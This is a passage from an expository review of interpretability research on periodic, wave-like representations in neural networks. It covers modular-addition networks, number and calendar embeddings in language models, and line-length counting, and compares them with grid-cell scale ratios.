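A wrong answer scores nearly as high as the correct one only if nearly all the random waves happen to be close to a peak there. Each additional frequency makes this less likely by a roughly constant factor, while the number of wrong answers grows in proportion to n, so the number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of n. At these settings, a tenfold increase in n requires about two more frequencies, and a modulus of a million would need 13 of the half a million available. Requiring a margin of half the maximum score raises the number for a modulus of 113 from 6 to 16, but the growth with n is still logarithmic.

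McCracken and colleagues checked this prediction on trained multilayer perceptrons and two kinds of transformer. The moduli spanned several orders of magnitude and included primes, powers of 2 and numbers with many divisors. In all three types of network, a logarithmic curve fitted the number of frequencies closely. The theorem does not penalize extra frequencies, so the small number is not by itself evidence that the networks use frequencies efficiently.

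### A period depends on the labels

A grid period is a physical distance that a rat has to cover, so a period of 40 cm is different from one of 80 cm. The length of a period has no comparable meaning for a network that adds modulo a prime.

Multiplying every number by a constant c, modulo n, renames the numbers but keeps the addition table correct, because ca + cb = c(a + b). The renaming does change the frequencies of the waves. A wave that completed k cycles over the old labels completes k/c cycles over the new ones, with the division done modulo n. If n is prime, a suitable c can turn any nonzero frequency into any other.

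Multiplying all the labels by 14 in Nanda's main network turns frequency 14 into frequency 1, and the whole set changes as follows:

| Labels | Frequencies | Periods | Scale ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 8.07, 3.23, 2.76, 2.69, 2.17 | 2.50, 1.17, 1.02, 1.24 |
| Multiplied by 14 | 1, 3, 11, 36, 54 | 113, 37.7, 10.3, 3.14, 2.09 | 3.00, 3.67, 3.27, 1.50 |

The renaming changes neither the network's weights nor its margin, but the second row could be mistaken for a hierarchical code, with one wave spanning the whole range and the next three each about a third as long as the one before. McCracken and colleagues use this kind of renaming to compare neurons. With a modulus of 59, they converted neurons from a multilayer perceptron and two transformers to frequency 1, and the response curves looked alike.

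The argument also applies to training. Each number starts as a separate symbol with its own random weights, so nothing in the network initially indicates that 5 comes after 4. Renaming the numbers leaves the odds of every possible starting point unchanged, provided the training pairs are a random sample. So if the modulus is prime, every frequency is equally likely to be learned. Half of the 56 possible frequencies have periods below 4, compared with 15 of the 20 learned in Nanda's five runs. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time, but chance is the only explanation here because the symmetry rules out a preference for short periods.

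Training could still favour certain combinations. If one frequency is three times another modulo n, that remains true under any renaming. According to He and colleagues, such pairs might occur because neurons that replace negative values with zero also produce small components at multiples of their frequency. These components weaken with the square of the multiple. Nanda's five runs contain three such pairs: 14 and 42, 17 and 51, and 32 and 17 (three times 32 is 96, which describes the same circle as 17). Random sets of the same sizes would contain about one such pair in total, and three or more roughly one time in ten, so this is at most weak evidence that these components affect which frequencies networks learn.

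A composite modulus breaks part of the symmetry, because the renaming only works if c and n have no common factor. With a modulus of 66, frequency 11 has a period of 6, and no renaming can turn it into frequency 1. McCracken and colleagues found that all their architectures learned frequencies that divide 66 more often than other frequencies. But networks often learned only one such frequency, alongside several that didn't divide 66, and neurons with either kind of frequency behaved in much the same way. The preference is for periods that divide the modulus, not for a particular ratio between periods.

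### How training chooses

If the task favours no frequency, something else must determine which ones a particular network learns. Ding and colleagues examined the network's random initial embeddings, which contain a little of every frequency. The stronger a frequency was at the start, the more often it survived training, with a correlation of 0.85. When they strengthened one frequency well above the others before training, it survived almost every time.

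He and colleagues explain such head starts with equations for a single neuron in a simplified network. Let α be the strength of one frequency in the neuron's input weights and β its strength in the output weights. Early in training,

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2n\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx n\,\alpha^2\cos D$$

where D is twice the input phase minus the output phase. Growth is fastest when D is zero, and training drives D towards zero. The frequencies don't interfere with one another at this stage. But each grows faster the stronger it already is, so a small lead soon becomes overwhelming. If all the frequencies in a neuron start equally strong, the one with the smallest misalignment wins. The value of k appears nowhere in the equations, so a long period has no advantage over a short one.

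This analysis assumes that waves are the right way to describe the weights. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, instead derive the waves from the training data. For a fixed a, adding a shifts every b by the same amount around the circle, and the waves are the patterns that keep their shape under every such shift. In the resulting equations, each nonzero frequency again develops independently of the others and in the same way.

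Wang and colleagues also find that weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, eliminates frequencies that don't grow quickly enough to overcome it. In their experiments, most neurons faded to almost nothing, while the few that grew became concentrated on a single frequency. Without weight decay, the network memorized the training pairs, including the tenth that had random answers, and got none of the test pairs right. A small amount of weight decay let it solve the task, and ten times as much prevented it from learning at all.

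A frequency's initial strength doesn't fully determine whether the network learns it. When Ding and colleagues made two frequencies much stronger at the start and reduced the rest to almost zero, one of the others sometimes grew back during training. They described the growth of the circles well with linear equations in which some pairs of circles help each other grow and others compete. The independent growth described by He and colleagues applies to the early stage of training, and the interactions may come later.

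Training doesn't always leave a neuron with a single frequency either. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proves that a lone neuron trained without weight decay has a positive probability of switching off permanently while its strength is still spread over more than one frequency. It can also end up memorizing one entry in the addition table. This doesn't contradict the results for whole networks, because a single neuron can't solve the task.

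The training method also affects how many neurons carry the waves, even when the task and the number of available neurons stay the same. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 256 neurons in each of two layers on a modulus of 31. With a standard method, the equivalent of about 154 neurons in the first layer carried the waves. Rescaling the learning signal so that every neuron received the same amount raised the number to 254. Both versions performed the same kind of calculation with waves, and accuracy on the test pairs was 99.8 per cent with the standard method and 97.6 per cent with the rescaled signal.

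## Which periods do language models use for numbers?

Two networks trained to add modulo a prime number rarely end up with the same frequencies, because the ones that remain after training depend on chance. Language models are much more alike, and models of very different designs have waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The text they learn from is full of prices, years and quantities, nearly all in decimal notation. Longer periods are harder to establish, and researchers picked some of them partly because they expected a decimal pattern.

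### Ten and its fractions

In GPT-2-XL, every whole number from 0 to 520 is a single token. Zhou and colleagues took the Fourier transform of these tokens' embeddings and found peaks at periods of 10, 5, 2.5 and 2. Several other pre-trained models had similar peaks. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on multiplication, the scores for the possible answers had a further peak at a period of about 3.3.

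These five periods are 10 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the harmonic series that a repeating last digit would produce. The set looks geometric only without 3.3 and 2.5, which some methods omit automatically. For example, Feucht and colleagues fitted probes only for whole-number periods.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned model depends on its periodic features by filtering some of them out while it solved addition problems. The filter's cutoff was a period of about 10. Without any filter, the model answered 99.7 per cent of the problems correctly.

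| Waves removed | From attention modules | From multilayer perceptrons | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods above about 10 | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Periods of about 10 or less | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing the long waves from the perceptrons produced answers that were wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Removing the short waves from the attention modules produced errors smaller than 6. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J, another language model, makes the first kind of mistake even with no waves removed. Nearly three quarters of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10.

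These waves came from pre-training on ordinary text, not from practice at addition. When Zhou and colleagues trained the GPT-2-XL architecture from scratch on the same problems, it reached 94.4 per cent accuracy and had no peaks at short periods. Its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller version, GPT-2-small, reached only 54 per cent from scratch, but 100 per cent in all five runs when it started with the number embeddings of a pre-trained model.

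### How firm are the longer periods?

Kantamneni and Tegmark found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360. The peak at 2 disappeared when they used 361 numbers instead of 360, presumably because a transform over an odd number of values has no wave with a period of exactly 2. They kept the period of 2 because many neurons responded to it.

They then tested whether a straight line plus waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 captured what the model uses. For example, they gave GPT-J the problem 20 + 35, replaced its activations for 20 with a reconstruction of those for 47, and measured how much the score for the new sum, 82, rose. On average, substituting the model's real activations raised the new sum's score by 8.34, and substituting the reconstruction raised it by 7.21. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09, so the waves matter.

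This test is less informative about the period of 100, because the fit covered only the numbers 0 to 99. A wave of period 100 completes one cycle over that range, so it can fit almost any gentle curve in the activations, whether or not anything repeats after 100. Its sine component also overlapped with the straight line. The pattern does not simply continue past 99, because GPT-J's activations jump at 100 along their main direction of variation.

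The neurons provide better evidence. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the roughly 4,600 neurons that mattered most for addition and measured how their inputs varied with the sum. The most common periods were again 2, 5, 10 and 100. But the sums only went up to 198, which is too short a range to locate a long period precisely. Any period between about 80 and 130 would produce a peak at 100 in the Fourier transform.

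Feucht and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B and found distinct peaks at periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. Above 20, the signal was still strong but spread over neighbouring periods. They also used periods of 50 and 100 because the probes fitted well there, Kantamneni and Tegmark had used 100, and both numbers suit a base-10 system. The two studies are therefore not independent evidence for a period of 100.

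Evidence from individual neurons again strengthens the case. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in one layer by their contribution to the answer, without selecting for any period. The neurons fell into six groups, which fired with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The team compared each neuron's output with probes for every period from 2 to 150, and the best match agreed with the neuron's own firing pattern. Silencing all 28, which make up 0.2 per cent of the layer's neurons, reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Silencing all the others in that layer left accuracy at 86 per cent. The remaining errors were mostly in problems with two large numbers, so the search may have missed some neurons with long periods.

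### Ten digits on a prism

A network that processes one digit at a time doesn't need periods of 20 or 100. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers, with a separate token for each digit. When trained only on problems and answers, it got fewer than 1 per cent right. It reached 100 per cent when the training examples initially included all the intermediate steps and the researchers gradually removed them.

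In the last layer of the successful network, the ten digits lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism. One direction separates even digits from odd ones, giving a wave of period 2. Two more directions arrange each group in a pentagon, giving a wave of period 5. Together they form a small residue code that identifies every digit. For example, 7 is the only odd digit that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5. The network that failed used the same ten symbols but showed no obvious pattern, so decimal notation alone does not produce the prism.

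The numerical fits are weaker evidence than they seem. Bai and colleagues took periods of 10, 5 and 2 from the earlier work on language models. Together with a constant term, waves with these periods explained 84 per cent of the variance in a typical dimension of the embeddings and 99 per cent in the last layer's activations. Adding periods of 3.33 and 2.5 made every fit perfect, but this was guaranteed, because ten adjustable terms can fit any values for ten digits. The 99 per cent is still convincing, but the 84 per cent is less so, because even the smaller set would explain about 56 per cent of the variance in random numbers.

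### A coincidence of base 10

The full set of periods reported for Llama (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) seems to support the economy argument. Numbers lie on a line, so the relevant prediction is the one-dimensional one, which puts the best scale ratio for a probabilistic decoder at about 2.3. The average ratio between successive periods in the set is 2.2, so a code with these periods would waste very few neurons.

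Decimal notation gives a simpler explanation. All six periods divide 100, so the last two digits of a number determine its phase in every wave. For example, the phase of 4,737 in a wave of period 20 depends only on the 37, whereas its phase in a wave of period 7 depends on all four digits. That makes period 7 much less convenient for a model that reads and writes numbers in decimal.

Base 10 also fixes the average ratio. Periods that follow the pattern 1, 2, 5, 10 take three steps to grow tenfold, so the average ratio between successive periods is the cube root of 10, or about 2.15. This is close to 2.3 only because people count in tens, and it would be the same for a network with any number of units.

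The closeness also depends on which divisors are in the set, which omits 4 and 25. Including them would lower the average ratio to 1.75, with some steps as small as 1.25. Only four periods, 2, 5, 10 and 20, have distinct peaks, which is too few to test the spacing decisively.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest a reason for using waves that resembles part of the economy argument. GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 99 lie close to a straight line, which explains 99.7 per cent of the variation along it. The model could in principle add two numbers by adding their positions on the line. When Kantamneni and Tegmark tried this, fewer than 20 per cent of the sums up to 100 were correct, while GPT-J got more than 80 per cent right. Small errors in position were enough to give the wrong number. They propose that the waves protect against such noise, and mention the error-correcting codes that other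 researchers have attributed to grid cells. Protection against noise would explain why a model benefits from several periods, but many different sets of periods would provide it.

### Spikes from counting alone

Fu and colleagues found the decimal spikes in a much wider range of systems, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3 and language models with other designs, such as Mamba and xLSTM. They also found the spikes in GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a single fixed list of values, and in the raw counts of numbers in text.

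To find out what the spikes depend on, Fu and colleagues trained transformers with 300 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, which they altered in various ways. In the most drastic version, they replaced every number with a random one, keeping each number as common as before. A year might become 10, for example. The numbers were then unrelated to the words around them and to each other, but the spikes at 2, 5 and 10 remained.

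A spike at one of these periods can therefore arise simply because people write some numbers more often than others. It is not evidence that the model has organised numbers efficiently, or even that it can classify them as odd or even.

### When can a model read the remainder?

Fu and colleagues therefore used a stricter test. They trained a linear probe to work out a number's remainder after division by T, written n mod T, from its embedding. For T = 10, the remainder is the last digit. They scored the probe with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

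$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

Fu and colleagues report the score as a percentage, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. At T = 10, a transformer scored 85% and Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent network, scored 78%. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, stayed at chance after training on the same text, even though it had more power at period 10 than the transformer.

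A linear probe provably needs some power at period T, or at T divided by a whole number, to read a number's remainder mod T. Without that power, when T is 10, the numbers ending in 3 have the same average embedding as those ending in 7 or any other digit, so the probe has no difference to use. But a spike in power is not sufficient, because power depends only on these averages and not on how widely the embeddings within each group scatter.

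Their proof uses an embedding with a single value for each number:

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10 \rfloor$$

The last term is the number without its last digit, so 473 gives 47. If A is 5 and B is 0.03, the numbers from 0 to 999 that end in 3 have values between 15 and 18, and those that end in 4 have values between 20 and 23. These groups don't overlap, so a probe can easily read the last digit. If B is 31 instead, the numbers ending in 3 have values of 15, 46, 77 and so on, and numbers with other endings fall between them. The probe then does barely better than guessing, although the power at period 10 has not changed.

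Something similar happens in the LSTM. The large variation among numbers with the same last digit hides the differences between the groups. Adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input directly to its output, raised the score to 39 at T = 10 and 85 at T = 2. Fu and colleagues criticise earlier work, including that of Zhou and colleagues, for inferring modular structure from spectra. The criticism is fair where the inference rests on spectra alone, but the filtering experiments had already shown that GPT-2-XL depends on its short waves.

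### Which remainders, and from what text?

The altered texts left the spikes almost unchanged but had large effects on the probe. These are the scores that Fu and colleagues report for the last digit:

| Training text | κ at T = 10 |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.4 |
| No more than eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Cut into pieces of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0 |
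| Cut into pieces of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced with a sequence from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number drawn at random | Chance |

A readable last digit therefore depends on both the surrounding words and the other numbers nearby. It also seems useful, because when Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on addition, the one trained on unaltered text learned considerably faster than the one trained on random numbers.

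In the 300-million-parameter transformer, the readable remainders were those for 2, 5 and 10. The score for 4 was 34.9, but knowing whether a number is odd or even would give 33 by itself, since it narrows four possible remainders to two. The scores for 3, 7 and 9 were near chance. Larger models can have many more readable remainders:

| Model | Parameters | T = 3 | T = 4 | T = 7 | T = 9 | T = 10 |
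|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | −3.5 | 64.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 99.8 | 82.0 | −10.2 | 10.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 98.8 | 98.4 | 84.4 | 92.0 | 99.9 |

So the number base does not explain every period. Decimal notation offers a shortcut for finding remainders when dividing by 3 or 9, because a number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits, but there is no such shortcut for 7. These results don't support the economy argument either, because DeepSeek-V3's embeddings contain readable remainders for nearly every whole number up to 10, rather than for a few well-spaced scales. A model also doesn't necessarily use every remainder that a probe can read. Llama-3-8B has an almost perfect probe score for 3, but Feucht and colleagues found only decimal peaks in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B during addition.

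### Changing the tokenizer and the base

The best way to tell whether the periods come from the number base or from economy is to change the base. Fu and colleagues did this with transformers they trained only on addition, so the periods could not come from word frequencies in human writing.

The periods that the networks learned depended heavily on how the tokenizer split numbers. When numbers of up to nine digits were split into three-digit tokens, the networks developed clear peaks and almost perfect scores for periods 2, 5 and 10. When each number fitted into a single token, the peaks varied with the training method and random seed, and the scores stayed near chance. In another comparison, on six-digit addition, the decimal periods appeared when the tokenizer split numbers into three-digit tokens but not when it kept most of them whole.

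The reason is that splitting a number into tokens turns ordinary addition into modular addition. To add 123,456 and 700,800, a network has to combine the tokens 456 and 800. Their sum is 1,256, but the network must write the token 256 and carry the 1. Each output token is a sum modulo 1,000, and the periods 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000. If every number is a single token, as in 456 + 300 = 756, the addition is not modular. This may also be why GPT-2-XL had no short waves when Zhou and colleagues trained it from scratch on sums that each fitted into one token.

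Fu and colleagues then trained networks on six-digit addition in three different bases:

| Base | Readable remainders | Scale ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 5, 10 | 2.5, 2 |
| 15 | 3, 5, 15 | 1.67, 3 |
| 16 | None | None |

The periods changed with the base used to write numbers, and so did the ratios between them. This suggests that economy did not set the periods, because the most economical ratio should not depend on how people write numbers.

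In base 16, a network developed peaks at arbitrary frequencies, and a probe could not distinguish odd numbers from even ones. This result is especially informative because the divisors 2, 4, 8 and 16 form a geometric progression with a ratio of 2, which is close to the one-dimensional optimum. Periods at those divisors would have suited both the notation and the economy argument.

Fu and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese remainder theorem. A remainder modulo 10 splits into two independent parts, the remainders modulo 2 and 5, and a remainder modulo 15 splits into those modulo 3 and 5. A remainder modulo 16 doesn't split, because the remainder modulo 8 determines those modulo 2 and 4. The explanation fits all three results, but 16 is the only one of the three bases that doesn't split. Base 9 doesn't split either, so it would provide another test. Base 12 should produce periods of 3,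 4 and 12, with ratios of 1.33 and 3, whereas under the economy argument the ratio would still be constant, near 2.3.

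## How are frequencies spaced for months, years and character counts?

Karkada and colleagues trace the periods that language models learn for the months to a symmetry in ordinary text, and their theory gives the frequency and strength of every wave. Decimal notation can't explain these periods, because the names of the months contain no digits. A model has to work out the number of characters in a line of text, because the text never states it, and a shortage of dimensions is more likely to matter for this task than for the months.

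### From word counts to waves

Word embedding models such as word2vec learn only from how often words occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues score each pair of words i and j by how far the pair departs from chance:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(P_{ij} + P_iP_j\right)}$$

Here P_ij is the probability of finding the two words close together, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. The score is zero for unrelated words and approaches 2 for words that occur together far more often than by chance.

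Earlier work showed that these models learn the strongest eigenvectors of the table M. An eigenvector is a list of values, one per word. Multiplying the list by M scales every value by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. Each learned eigenvector supplies one coordinate of the embeddings, with an amplitude equal to the square root of its eigenvalue.

Translation symmetry means that the score depends only on the distance between two words, so January and March have the same score as June and August. Write this score as C(|a|) for two months that are a apart. Multiplying the table by a cosine wave of frequency k then gives, for the month at position x,

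$$\sum_a C(|a|)\cos\big(k(x+a)\big) = \cos(kx)\sum_a C(|a|)\cos(ka)$$

where the sum runs over all the steps around the year. Each term on the left splits into a cosine part and a sine part. The sine parts cancel because a step forward and an equal step back have the same score. What remains is the original wave times a number that doesn't depend on x, so the wave is an eigenvector and the number is its eigenvalue. A sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue, and together the two waves place the months on a circle. None of this depends on the form of C.

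### A harmonic series of months

A wave must complete a whole number of cycles per year to continue smoothly from December to January. Karkada and colleagues set the length of the year to 2, so a wave with n cycles per year has the frequency kₙ = πn. With twelve months, n can range from 1 to 6, giving periods of 12/n months.

The function C affects only the strength of each wave. In English Wikipedia, the score falls roughly exponentially as the time between two months grows. If it falls by a factor of e over a time σ, and the points are close together, the amplitude of wave n is

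$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2 k_n^2}}$$

The table uses their exact formula for twelve points, with σ set to three months as an illustration.

| Cycles per year | Period in months | Ratio to next period | Amplitude relative to longest wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.33 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 2 | | 0.30 |

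The periods form a harmonic series with decreasing amplitudes. The ratios between periods match those that peak selection predicts for grid modules, although the cause is unrelated. A different σ would change only the last column.

An embedding with limited capacity keeps the strongest waves, which here have periods of 12, 6 and 4 months. The geometric set of 12, 6 and 3 months would replace the 4-month wave with the weaker 3-month wave.

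The difference from grid cells is clearer for dates than for months. In the economy argument, an animal that needs higher resolution over the same range adds modules at the same ratio. Karkada and colleagues treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words and found the predicted waves in the embeddings of all 365 dates. The longest periods are still a year, half a year and a third of a year. The extra resolution comes from shorter waves, and the ratio between successive periods gets closer to 1 as they shorten. With 365 dates there are 182 possible periods, and the shortest two differ by less than 1 per cent.

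### Years don't wrap around

Historical years have no point at which the end meets the beginning, so their waves don't have to fit the span a whole number of times. For an exponential C and a span of length 2, Karkada and colleagues derive the frequencies from

$$\text{sine waves: } \tan k = -\sigma k, \qquad \text{cosine waves: } \cot k = \frac{1}{k} + \sigma(1+\sigma)\,k$$

Each equation has many positive solutions, which must be found numerically. In ascending order, the frequencies alternate between the two equations, and the first belongs to a sine wave. Each frequency now has a single wave instead of a pair.

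For a span of 100 years over which the score falls by a factor of e every 25 years, the longest six periods are about 137, 90, 62, 48, 39 and 33 years, with ratios of 1.52, 1.46, 1.27, 1.25 and 1.18. The first period is longer than the span, so the embeddings contain only part of its cycle. Someone who measured just the three longest periods would get ratios of 1.52 and 1.46, which are close to each other and to the average grid-cell ratio in rats, and could easily mistake the periods for a geometric progression. Measuring the fourth period would show that the ratio falls to 1.27.

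A linear probe can recover the year as a weighted sum of these waves. In Karkada and colleagues' analysis, the squared error of the best probe is inversely proportional to the number of components it uses, and the embeddings of the years from 1900 to 2020 follow this trend. Making the estimate ten times more precise would therefore take about a hundred times as many components. In a hierarchical grid code, each new module multiplies the resolution by the same factor, so a tenfold improvement takes only two or three more modules. Part of this gap comes from the decoder, because a nonlinear readout could extract more information from the same waves.

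### How well do the predictions fit?

Karkada and colleagues estimated σ from word counts in 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, then predicted the embeddings without further fitting. The predicted curves closely match both word embeddings and the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The theory predicts the frequencies and relative amplitudes correctly, but usually not the overall size of the waves. It treats all the eigenvalues of the table as positive, but about half are negative in real text.

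Real words also break the symmetry in places. "May" sits off the circle in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they calculated the main directions of variation. In Gemma, "May" is also off the circle when it appears alone, but not when the prompt makes clear that it is a month. The curve for the years has kinks at the two world wars, which many Wikipedia articles discuss. Gemma also splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations. This similarity comes from notation, as do the decimal periods in number embeddings, and in a Fourier transform it could be mistaken for the waves that come from history.

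Language models may not represent years as evenly spaced. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found hints that GPT-2 small places the years of the twentieth century on a logarithmic scale, with larger distances between recent years. A feature that repeats at regular intervals along such a scale would not have a fixed period in years.

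In a harder test of the theory, Karkada and colleagues set the score of every pair of months to zero, which removed any direct association between months. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the rest of the 25,000-word table. The months still formed a circle in the right order, as the theory predicted, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In a smaller table, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

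Having fewer dimensions helps preserve the circle. With 25,000 dimensions, the embeddings could reproduce the artificial zeros, and the circle should disappear. With 1,000, they keep mainly the patterns that many words share. But the number of dimensions doesn't determine the periods, because the seasonal words have the same symmetry as the months and produce the same whole-number frequencies.

Karkada and colleagues suggest that a similar process might occur in the brain. A grid cell's firing pattern is roughly the sum of a few waves, and the places an animal passes through one after another are somewhat like words that occur together. This could explain why grid cells fire in periodic patterns, but Karkada and colleagues don't derive a ratio between modules. Applied directly to a closed room, their argument would probably give shrinking ratios like those for the years.

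### Circles of days and months

Researchers found these circles before there was a theory to explain them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into a few active features from a large learned dictionary. They grouped features that pointed in similar directions and looked for groups whose features only made sense together. In GPT-2, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for the days and months.

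They then gave the models problems such as "Two days from Monday is".

| Model | Days correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task. In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues moved the starting day or month to another point on the circle and replaced the rest of the layer's activations with their average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping the whole layer. The circle therefore represents the starting day or month, but the model may do the addition elsewhere. Llama-3.1-8B uses its decimal features to add.

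Engels and colleagues fitted a circle with one cycle per week or year. They didn't look for shorter cycles, so there is no ratio between frequencies to compare.

They checked whether the circle of days is continuous. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Tuesday" sat slightly towards Monday, and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt that it represents time. Mentioning a clock time moved a day by at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day along the circle changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a direction taken from the difference between late and early times changed it by one to two hours.

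Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. On seven points, six cycles per week trace the same circle as one, so calling the period seven days assumes a smooth path between the days. A rat can stand anywhere between two firing points, so researchers can measure a grid cell's whole wave, but nothing meaningful seems to lie between two days of the week. The vocabulary also fixes the resolution at seven, whereas in the economy argument resolution is a goal neurons must meet.

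### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The text doesn't state how many characters are in the current line, and the model receives tokens rather than letters. It therefore has to add up the tokens' lengths, infer the line width from earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit.

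They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's activations for each character count. The averages trace a winding curve, and six directions capture 95 per cent of their variation. A linear probe still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so a good linear fit doesn't prove that a model stores a quantity along a straight line. Replacing the activations in only these six directions changed whether the model started a new line.

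Ten features from a learned dictionary tile the curve. One responds to counts of about 35 to 55, and another to about 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count rises. Dictionaries of different sizes contained features with very similar ranges, so the tiling is probably not an artifact of the method. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* also reports features with hill-shaped responses to position in a line, in openly available models.

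Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten features to place cells on a straight track, since each responds to one stretch of the line of text. They compare another set of features that respond as the end of the line approaches to boundary cells, which fire at a certain distance from a wall. They don't compare any of these features to grid cells, and none of the features responds at regular intervals.

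Gurnee and colleagues don't report a constant ratio between the widths of successive features, which a geometric progression would require. They relate the widening to the way brains represent larger numbers less precisely. Counting errors might also contribute. The model bases its count partly on the number of tokens and their average length, so its errors could build up along the line.

The waves appear in the curve as a whole. When Gurnee and colleagues compared the activations for two counts, the similarity fell as the counts moved apart, became negative, and then turned positive again. They call this rebound "ringing" and the matching bends in the curve "ripples". Sines and cosines describe the curve well, capturing at most 10 per cent less of the variation than the best set of the same number of directions. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the widening.

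A curve made of waves is useful because a model can shift it with a linear transformation. Adding a fixed amount to a position on a circle is a rotation, which is linear. An attention head applies a linear transformation to two tokens' activations and then compares them with an inner product. One head in Claude uses this to line up each character count with a slightly larger line width, so the head responds strongly when the line is nearly full. Other heads use different offsets, and together the heads estimate how many characters are left. Rotation works for waves of any frequency, so this benefit doesn't favour a particular ratio between frequencies.

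Word statistics alone can't account for this curve, because no word means "42 characters into a line". The task of predicting line breaks is a more likely cause. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, a small transformer trained on this task abruptly formed a similar curve just as its predictions became accurate. Removing the curve had no effect early in training and did more damage as the curve took shape.

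### Do ripples show economy?

Gurnee and colleagues explain the ripples as a compromise. Giving each of 150 counts its own dimension would be wasteful. Putting them all on one line would require either very long activation vectors or gaps too small to distinguish from noise. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinct without such long vectors.

They illustrate this with points on a circle, each meant to resemble its neighbours and be unrelated to all the others. That is easy in 150 dimensions. The closest approximation in five dimensions keeps a constant and the two slowest waves, each with a sine and a cosine. If all the parts have equal strength, the similarity of two points separated by an angle θ is

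$$s(\theta) = \frac{1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta}{5}$$

This is 1 at 0 degrees, 0 at 72, about −0.25 at 108 and 0.2 at 180, so it falls and then rebounds, as in Claude. The frequencies are 1 and 2, and two more dimensions would add 3. Economizing on dimensions in this way therefore leads to a harmonic series.

If the two extra dimensions held frequency 4 instead, the periods would form a geometric progression with a ratio of 2. Close neighbours would be easier to tell apart, but points on opposite sides of the circle would have a similarity of 0.43. With frequencies 1, 2 and 3, no two distant points have a similarity above 0.16. The best spacing depends on how the code is used. A model that compares positions with a single inner product needs distant points to have low similarity. The decoders in the grid-cell argument don't need this, because they use modules with longer periods to rule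 out distant points.

Ripples alone are not evidence that dimensions are scarce. Karkada and colleagues derive the same ripples for historical years while assuming that the embedding has all the dimensions it needs, because the higher-frequency waves bend the curve anyway. Ringing, in which similarity rebounds with distance, is better evidence. When every wave is present and the score falls exponentially around a circle, similarity declines steadily with distance. A rebound therefore suggests that the higher-frequency waves are missing, as they would be if dimensions were scarce. Gurnee and colleagues also reproduced ringing in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the rest. They did not retrain Claude with more or fewer dimensions, so the effect of its own dimension budget is untested.

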